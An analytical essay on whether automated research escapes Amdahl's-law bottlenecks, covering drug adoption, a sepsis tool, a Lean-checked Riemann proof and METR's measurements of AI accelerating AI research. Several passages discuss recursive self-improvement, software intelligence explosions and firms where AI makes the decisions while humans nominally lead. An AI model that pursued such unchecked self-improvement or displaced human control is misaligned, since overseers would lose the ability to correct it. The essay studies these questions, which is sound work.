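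Better AI could directly lower two of the four barriers on the list, which weakens the claim that faster research wouldn't help. Reliability is a property of the AI itself, and connecting systems is largely programming, which AI already does, though better AI can't change a law. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

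### A heart drug's first ten years

Entresto, made by the Swiss company Novartis, treats heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. In a trial with more than 8,400 patients, 21.8 per cent of those on Entresto died of heart or circulatory disease or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 26.5 per cent of those on an older drug. Gregg Fonarow and colleagues estimated in 2016 that giving it to every suitable American could prevent about 28,000 deaths a year. Doctors were slow to prescribe it:

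| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | The trial stops early because the benefit is clear |
| July 2015 | The FDA approves Entresto |
| July 2015 to June 2016 | Only 2.3 per cent of suitable patients in a large hospital registry go home with a prescription |
| May 2016 | American heart specialists' guidelines recommend it |
| By late 2017 | About 13 per cent of suitable patients in a survey of clinics take it |
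| 2018 | Worldwide sales pass $1 billion a year |
| 2024 | Worldwide sales reach $7.8 billion |

Before prescribing Entresto, a doctor had to decide that one large trial justified changing the treatment of a patient who seemed stable. Entresto cost about $12.50 a day at launch, while the older drugs cost pennies, so many insurers made doctors ask for permission first. Doctors also had to learn how to switch patients safely, because anyone on the most common older type of drug must stop it 36 hours before starting Entresto to avoid dangerous swelling. Patients then needed blood tests, blood pressure checks and gradual increases in dose. AI could find suitable patients, complete the insurer's forms and schedule the checks, but the insurer would still decide whether to pay.

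Sales passed half their 2024 level more than six years after approval. This is a rough measure of adoption, since Novartis also launched the drug in more countries and the FDA approved it for more patients in 2021. Still, if the medicine in the 12-year example took another six years to reach half its eventual users, the total would be 18 years. Instant discovery would make the pipeline 1.29 times as fast, instead of 1.5. Discovery ten times faster and trials half as long would make it 1.6 times as fast, instead of 2.3.

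Adoption can be faster. The FDA approved Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug, in December 2013, and sales reached $10.3 billion the next year, even though a course cost $84,000. Combined with other drugs, it cured about 90 per cent of patients with the most common form of the disease, usually in 12 weeks, and a blood test could confirm the cure. By contrast, about 21 people had to take Entresto for a little over two years to spare one of them a hospital stay or death, and patients couldn't tell whether they were the one spared. If AI finds medicines with large, visible effects, people will probably adopt them faster too.

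The number of new products could also slow adoption. If AI produced ten times as many useful medicines, doctors would have ten times as many to learn about. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI's discoveries could be "stranded" in more output than any human institution can understand or use. An AI that recommends the right drug while the doctor is writing a prescription would ease this problem, provided doctors had good reason to trust it.

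### A warning system for sepsis

Software can reach its users much faster than a drug. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offers a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced it since 2017. The tool needed no FDA review and ran inside software the hospitals already had.

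Good evidence came later. In June 2021, Tech Brew (2021) reported an outside study that scored the tool's accuracy at 63 per cent, against the 76 per cent Epic claimed. The score is the chance that the tool ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so a coin toss would score 50 per cent. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), another study in 2024 found that the tool did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before doctors had begun tests or treatment. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

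Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It fits their argument only partly, because hundreds of hospitals had the tool before outsiders published a thorough test. The case is better evidence that a poor product can spread widely when it is easy to install, which gives doctors a reason to distrust the next one.

Adopting a tool also takes more than installing it. Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, so each hospital has to check it on its own patients. Duke University's hospital introduced a different sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, and a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes its success to staff and their expert knowledge as well as to the technology. Payment rules matter too, because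 AI that prevents procedures can lose a hospital money if insurers pay for each procedure, but can earn it money if they pay for good results, as Sendak, Gulamali and Balu note.

### Agents and new firms

The researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the best case against Narayanan's view in their 2025 debate (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Cotra argues that the first places where AI has explosive effects matter more than the last hospital or law firm to adopt it, which may take decades. Cotra also suggests that AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, and so need far less practice in each workplace. For example, millions of rounds of video games might reduce the real-world data needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million examples to 10,000.

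An AI with such skills could do much of the work of adoption itself, such as connecting a new program to a company's old ones, moving the data and teaching the staff. Narayanan told Cotra that a general assistant which could reliably send emails and book flights by 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift".

The 2026 evidence is mixed. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An accuracy score of 70 per cent could mean that an agent always succeeds at seven tasks in ten, so a company can safely give it those seven, or that it fails at any task three times in ten without warning, which makes it almost useless for unsupervised work.

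Agents can now work for very long periods. In May, Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) criticise the company for releasing neither the code nor the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but accept that agents can make progress on some long tasks without getting stuck. But building a new program from detailed instructions is easier than introducing one in a hospital whose staff have never written down how they work.

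New firms could avoid that problem by organising themselves around AI from the start. Cotra imagines companies in which people are chief executives only on paper, because any firm that didn't let AI decide would lose to those that did. Such firms would still take time to grow. If they began with 0.1 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would need nine years to reach half of it. If their share quadrupled every year, they would need four and a half, but they would still have to win customers and get the same permits as everyone else.

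In 2025 Narayanan agreed that companies would come to rely on AI this heavily, but expected it to take decades. In the 2026 talk, he calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian" and wants policy to prevent it. This is a reason to slow such adoption, but it doesn't show that adoption will be slow. In a related objection, the blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies.

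The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues that challenges Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Using more than four decades of data on American firms, Fort's team found that companies get at least as many ideas from each research dollar as before, and that those ideas still help them grow. But something common to all firms has been slowing growth. The Economic Innovation Group suggests that ideas may be spreading more slowly from the best firms to the rest, or that too few new firms are starting. If so, many more ideas from AI might add little to growth by themselves. The study doesn't identify the cause, though, and counting patents can miss a fall in the value of each idea.

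### When slow adoption slows research

Slow adoption can also reduce the amount of research by delaying the revenue that pays for it. Suppose a medicine could earn $1 billion a year and has ten years on the market before cheap copies arrive. It earns $5 billion in total if sales rise steadily to that level over the ten years, and $9 billion if they reach it in two. A company that spends a fifth of its revenue on research would have $800 million more to spend with the faster rise. This effect is weaker where governments or investors pay for research in advance, as Isomorphic's investors did before its first human trial.

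Some research also needs data that only use can provide. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much developers could expand each round of testing on real roads.

Self-driving cars should not be widely used without evidence that they are safe, but much of that evidence has to come from driving them. American roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. At 25 miles an hour, day and night, this would take 100 cars twelve and a half years and 10,000 cars less than seven weeks. But the company should not put 10,000 cars on the road until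 there is good evidence from a smaller fleet that they are safe.

Simulation or the general skills Cotra describes could break this circle. Narayanan told Cotra that developing a real-world ability, such as driving, almost entirely in a laboratory would be among the most convincing evidence against a speed limit.

### When the inventor is the first user

A company that uses its own inventions doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt them. An AI company can give its engineers a better coding model as soon as it is ready, without a sales contract or an insurer's permission, and the engineers see at once where it fails in their work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that AI would expand the effective workforces of leading laboratories from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years. In *The avalanche that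 hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is already dramatically speeding up AI development, and cites an assessment that METR made after three months inside Anthropic.

| Product | First users | What research loses if outsiders adopt slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Patients | Revenue, and reports of rare side effects |
| Self-driving car | Passengers | Revenue and driving data |
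| AI that writes code | The company's own engineers | Mainly revenue |

Cotra worries that AI companies will use this freedom to concentrate on AI and chip research, and sell just enough to keep going. The rest of the world might then see little change until a far more capable AI arrived all at once. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because much of what AI has to learn comes from use outside the laboratory. But he says it would be strong evidence for Cotra's view if companies gave their AI broad authority over internal decisions.

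In a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does, Narayanan argues that even if every defined task were automated, people would still have to do the work that connects the tasks, which is hard to specify. Narayanan also wants people to keep doing this work so that they stay in control. The bottleneck may therefore last partly because companies or governments choose to keep it.

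An AI company that uses its own products still depends on its customers. Training new models takes a great deal of computing power, and investors may stop paying for it if sales disappoint. Internal use also gives the company information mainly about its own kind of work. Engineers who test a model on code all day will find its programming mistakes, but they won't learn how well it works on a hospital ward.

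## Do mathematics and AI research escape the limit?

Automated research should have fewer slow stages in mathematics than in any other field, because mathematicians can find and check a proof using only thought and calculation, without recruiting patients or building factories.

### A proof checked in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

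Checking used to take far longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After about four years, the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales and a large team then took until 2014 to finish a version that a computer could check.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes what they checked. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

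1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. No flaw in Lean let a false proof through. Several other checking programs, written in different languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these come with proofs of their own that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

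People still had work to do before and after the checks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose the problem and guided Claude for months. Volunteers had written the definitions in Mathlib over several years. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody has to check that the statement is the right one. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and well known. It would take longer in a new field whose basic definitions aren't in Mathlib yet.

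The main step left for humans is to understand the proof. Alpöge released no readable paper and said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 17 years to read at 40 pages a day. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

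AI may shorten that work too. Rubinstein wrote the guide with three AI systems and had a second version ready two days after the announcement. By 25 November there was also a Lean proof of 76,000 lines, about 1/220 the length of the first.

How much the missing explanation matters depends on what people want from the proof. Many earlier theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and they lost that condition as soon as the proof passed its checks, whether or not anyone understood it. Mathematicians who want to use the proof's methods on other problems need to understand it, or have an AI that can. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, has yet to recognise the proof. The institute's rules require publication and then at least two years for mathematicians to accept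 the result, but this delays only the prize.

Attention may also become scarce. Torres mentions that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Computers can check thousands of these, but mathematicians can study only a few closely. Mathematics has come very close to escaping Amdahl's limit in establishing what is true, because a theorem needs no manufacturing and people had spent years building a fast, reliable way to check proofs.

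### Why AI research needs more than thinking

AI research also happens on computers, but most of its ideas can't be proved right. Researchers instead think of a change, write the code, run an experiment and evaluate the result. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Participants found AI most useful for engineering, especially coding. Choosing what to investigate and interpreting surprising results were harder to automate.

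Suppose a project takes two weeks to plan, four to code, three to run and one to evaluate. If AI does the planning and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks instead of ten, a speedup of 2.2. Running the experiment now takes up 65 per cent of the time. If researchers use the time saved to produce ten times as many ideas, they also need ten times as much processing power, or compute, to test them.

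*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that companies use for experiments from the compute they need to train new models and run existing ones. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among these uses, because a chip that is running an AI researcher can't test that researcher's idea at the same time.

Compute is still easier to expand than the number of patients with a rare disease. Companies can buy more chips, better algorithms get more out of each chip, and careful researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. But if an experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's best model, better algorithms may not help, because the company will use them to build a larger model and the experiments will have to grow with it.

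### Can more thinking make up for less compute?

The question matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without any new chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the yearly improvement in the quality of algorithms, A, as:

improvement in A ∝ A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, which combines compute and labour. As before, φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The parameter λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at the same time.

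Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to A. If labour can readily replace compute, F eventually grows in proportion to A too. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), so it keeps rising if φ + λ is greater than 1.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below one, fixed compute caps F, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then explode only if φ is greater than 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

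Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies moved a growing share of their spending to it. This suggests an elasticity of 2.58, well above one. But when they counted experiments at the scale of the best models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10, which is effectively zero. Those models had grown so fast that each experiment became more expensive even though compute was getting cheaper.

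Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and labour increases a hundredfold while compute stays the same. Research effort would rise about 35-fold under the elasticity estimate of 2.58, and not at all under the estimate of zero.

Neither estimate can settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in their data, which makes the second estimate especially weak. Their paper is more useful for showing that the disagreement depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

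Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, believes that software progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether doubling the total research effort more than doubles the quality of software. If it does, each round of improvement enables a larger one. This condition is the same as φ + λ > 1.

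Eth and Davidson also consider the time it takes to train new models. A training run can last months, and more thinking doesn't make the chips run faster. But if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train the same model in half the time instead of training a better one in the same time. Training time therefore slows the feedback loop but doesn't necessarily stop it.

Ege Erdil, formerly of the research institute Epoch AI, expects software progress to stall if compute stops growing. Past advances in algorithms came while companies were rapidly adding chips, so they don't show that researchers could have made them without the extra chips. In 2024 Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research in several fields. Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence as mixed. They think returns may be high enough for an explosion if labour can replace compute, but Erdil thinks it probably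 can't.

Some algorithms give large gains only at large scale, which supports Erdil's view. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text, might multiply the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. Researchers who could run only small experiments might discard it.

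Davidson accepts that such algorithms make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. If companies measure progress every few months, their training runs grow little between measurements, so the extra chips can't account for much of the measured gain. This is a reasonable way to read past data, but it depends on a guess about what companies measure, and Davidson asks them to publish the figures.

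*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that, for an intelligence explosion to occur, AI would have to take over more research tasks and also become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations. But the paper doesn't model shortages of compute for experiments or training, so the probability should be lower if the number of chips is fixed.

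### Faster tasks and faster progress

The participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about what would happen as AI took over more research. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

| Model | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI removes each bottleneck in turn, and progress keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but further improvements become too hard to find |
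| Amdahl's law | Some work resists automation and sets the pace |
| Expanding pie | Automation keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do |

They conclude that evidence may not settle the disagreement in advance. If AI has trouble using a mouse, pessimists see a limit, while optimists see a software problem that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over half the tasks, optimists expect it to take over the rest sooner, while pessimists reply that it has done the easy half. Progress could look similar in all four models for the first few years.

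In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Critics called this a bet against Amdahl's law, because research consists of many activities and the slowest would hold back the rest.

One defence used an imaginary project with 200 activities. People need one year for each of 199 activities and 100 years for the last. An AI that is half as fast as people at the 199, but 100 times as fast at the last, would finish the project in two years instead of 100. These times hold only if all the activities run at the same time. If people did them one after another, they would need 299 years, and the AI would need 399.

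Critics replied that no single activity dominates AI research in this way. They also defended Amdahl's law as a lesson from long experience of how complex systems divide into parts, not just a formula. Neither side had measurements of a whole research process. The example does show that AI could be worse than people at most tasks and still speed up a project enormously, provided it was very good at the stage that limits the project's speed.

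Better measurements came in November 2026, after the evaluator METR had sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

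This is much closer to a measure of the whole process than earlier figures for single tasks:

| What changed | Speedup | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Code each Anthropic contributor adds per day | 8 | Coding |
| Anthropic staff's informal estimates of their own speedup | About 12 | Researchers' work |
| Speeding up one training script with a newer model instead of an older one | 1.8 | One task |
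| Improvement of Anthropic's models on the benchmark index | 1.9 | The whole research process, including compute |

The third figure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People working with Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

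Amdahl's law would predict a difference like the one between 12 and 1.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must have sped up far more than the company's overall progress. Models improve through both better software and more training compute. If software normally accounts for between half and two-thirds of progress, and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

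Finding better software also takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, speeding up software progress by some factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. Because the size of the software acceleration is uncertain, Cotra estimates that labour must speed up four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so labour may now need to speed up about ten times.

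That is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumed shares and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. If Cotra is roughly right, making researchers ten times as fast has made AI progress only twice as fast.

The Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, analysis gives AI less of the credit.

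If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will also buy more compute to test their ideas. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone would take a 3.5-fold speedup in labour. Doubling both labour and compute would also double progress, with labour contributing 55 per cent of the gain. If we multiply that share by METR's 80 per cent, AI accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration.

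Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't answer Tadepalli, because training compute is different from compute for experiments. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That fits Tadepalli's account, because a company can avoid a shortage of experiments as long as it can keep buying chips. The finding doesn't show that progress would continue if the company could no longer buy them.

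Outsiders can't examine the matter much further. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. The published figure also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how companies divide their compute, which would help to test Tadepalli's explanation.

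The index mainly measures well-specified tasks, where AI has improved fastest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI is weaker at tasks that require judgement. When AI models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Evaluation could therefore hold back AI research even if compute doesn't.

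Real projects also seem harder than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 and 41 times those the companies observed. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a measure of how much of a researcher's job AI can do. It doesn't rule out a doubling of overall progress, since automating many short tasks can save a lot of time in total.

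### What if AI learns to do the other stages?

The strongest reply to the argument from Amdahl's law is that AI research is different from other research. A better AI might help a hospital run trials, which a better battery wouldn't do. If automated research produces AI and robots that can do almost any work, they could take over the slow stages everywhere else.

In the example of the 12-year medicine, the changes would add up like this:

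| Change, added to those above it | Time to reach patients | Speedup | What it needs besides capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant discovery | 8 years | 1.5 | Fast laboratories |
| Instant review | 7 years | 1.7 | Regulators willing to decide as soon as the evidence arrives |
| Trials half as long | 3.75 years | 3.2 | Enough patients, and simpler rules and contracts |
| Trials in one year | 1.5 years | 8 | Benefits that appear within months, or a reliable early sign of them |

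The speedup rises slowly at first because the remaining stages still make up most of the total time. Once only 3.75 years remain, removing another 2.25 makes the pipeline 2.5 times as fast. The half-year launch is then a third of the remaining 1.5 years, and removing it too would make the pipeline 12 times as fast as it was originally.

Suppose AI made one of the four changes possible every three years. The pipeline would be only 1.7 times as fast after six years, but eight times as fast after twelve. Slow early progress is therefore weak evidence about what happens once AI can work on the binding stage, though many people would conclude from it that trials had set a permanent limit.

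A larger speedup can save one patient less time, however. Instant discovery saves four years, while the final cut to the trials saves a little over two. The speedup matters more when each medicine builds on what doctors learned from the last. A century has room for about eight generations of medicines that take 12 years each, and for 66 that take a year and a half.

Gains could also be sudden because one ability may help with several stages. An accurate model of the human body would help researchers find better molecules, predict who would benefit from them and tell early in a trial whether they were working. It would also leave reviewers with fewer doubts to resolve. Discovery, trials and review could therefore all become shorter within a few years of each other.

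Whether AI research leads to such abilities is uncertain. Toner and colleagues say it depends on how much data an AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task and how often it has to try something, see the result and try again. If finding a treatment takes ten one-year trials, each designed from the last one's results, it takes ten years however fast the AI thinks between trials. An AI that learned enough from each trial to need only three trials would finish in three years.

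Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and James Tillman, discusses the possibility that AI will excel in the laboratory but not outside it. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a software explosion. That may be right, since AI can improve its software within the data centre. Medicine could still lag behind, because it depends on the results of trials that nobody has run yet.

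Robots take time to build as well. If their number doubled every year, a thousandfold increase would take ten years. If robots built the factories and the number doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years. Capable AI could shorten the doubling time, but building robots would still require materials, energy and permission.

An AI might show that instant review was safe, but a legislature or regulator would still have to allow it. They can act quickly when they want to, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines, or refuse for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Governments have less control over delays caused by biology. A government could allow one-year trials tomorrow, without any AI, but a drug that takes three years to show a benefit would fail them unless doctors had a reliable way to detect that benefit sooner.
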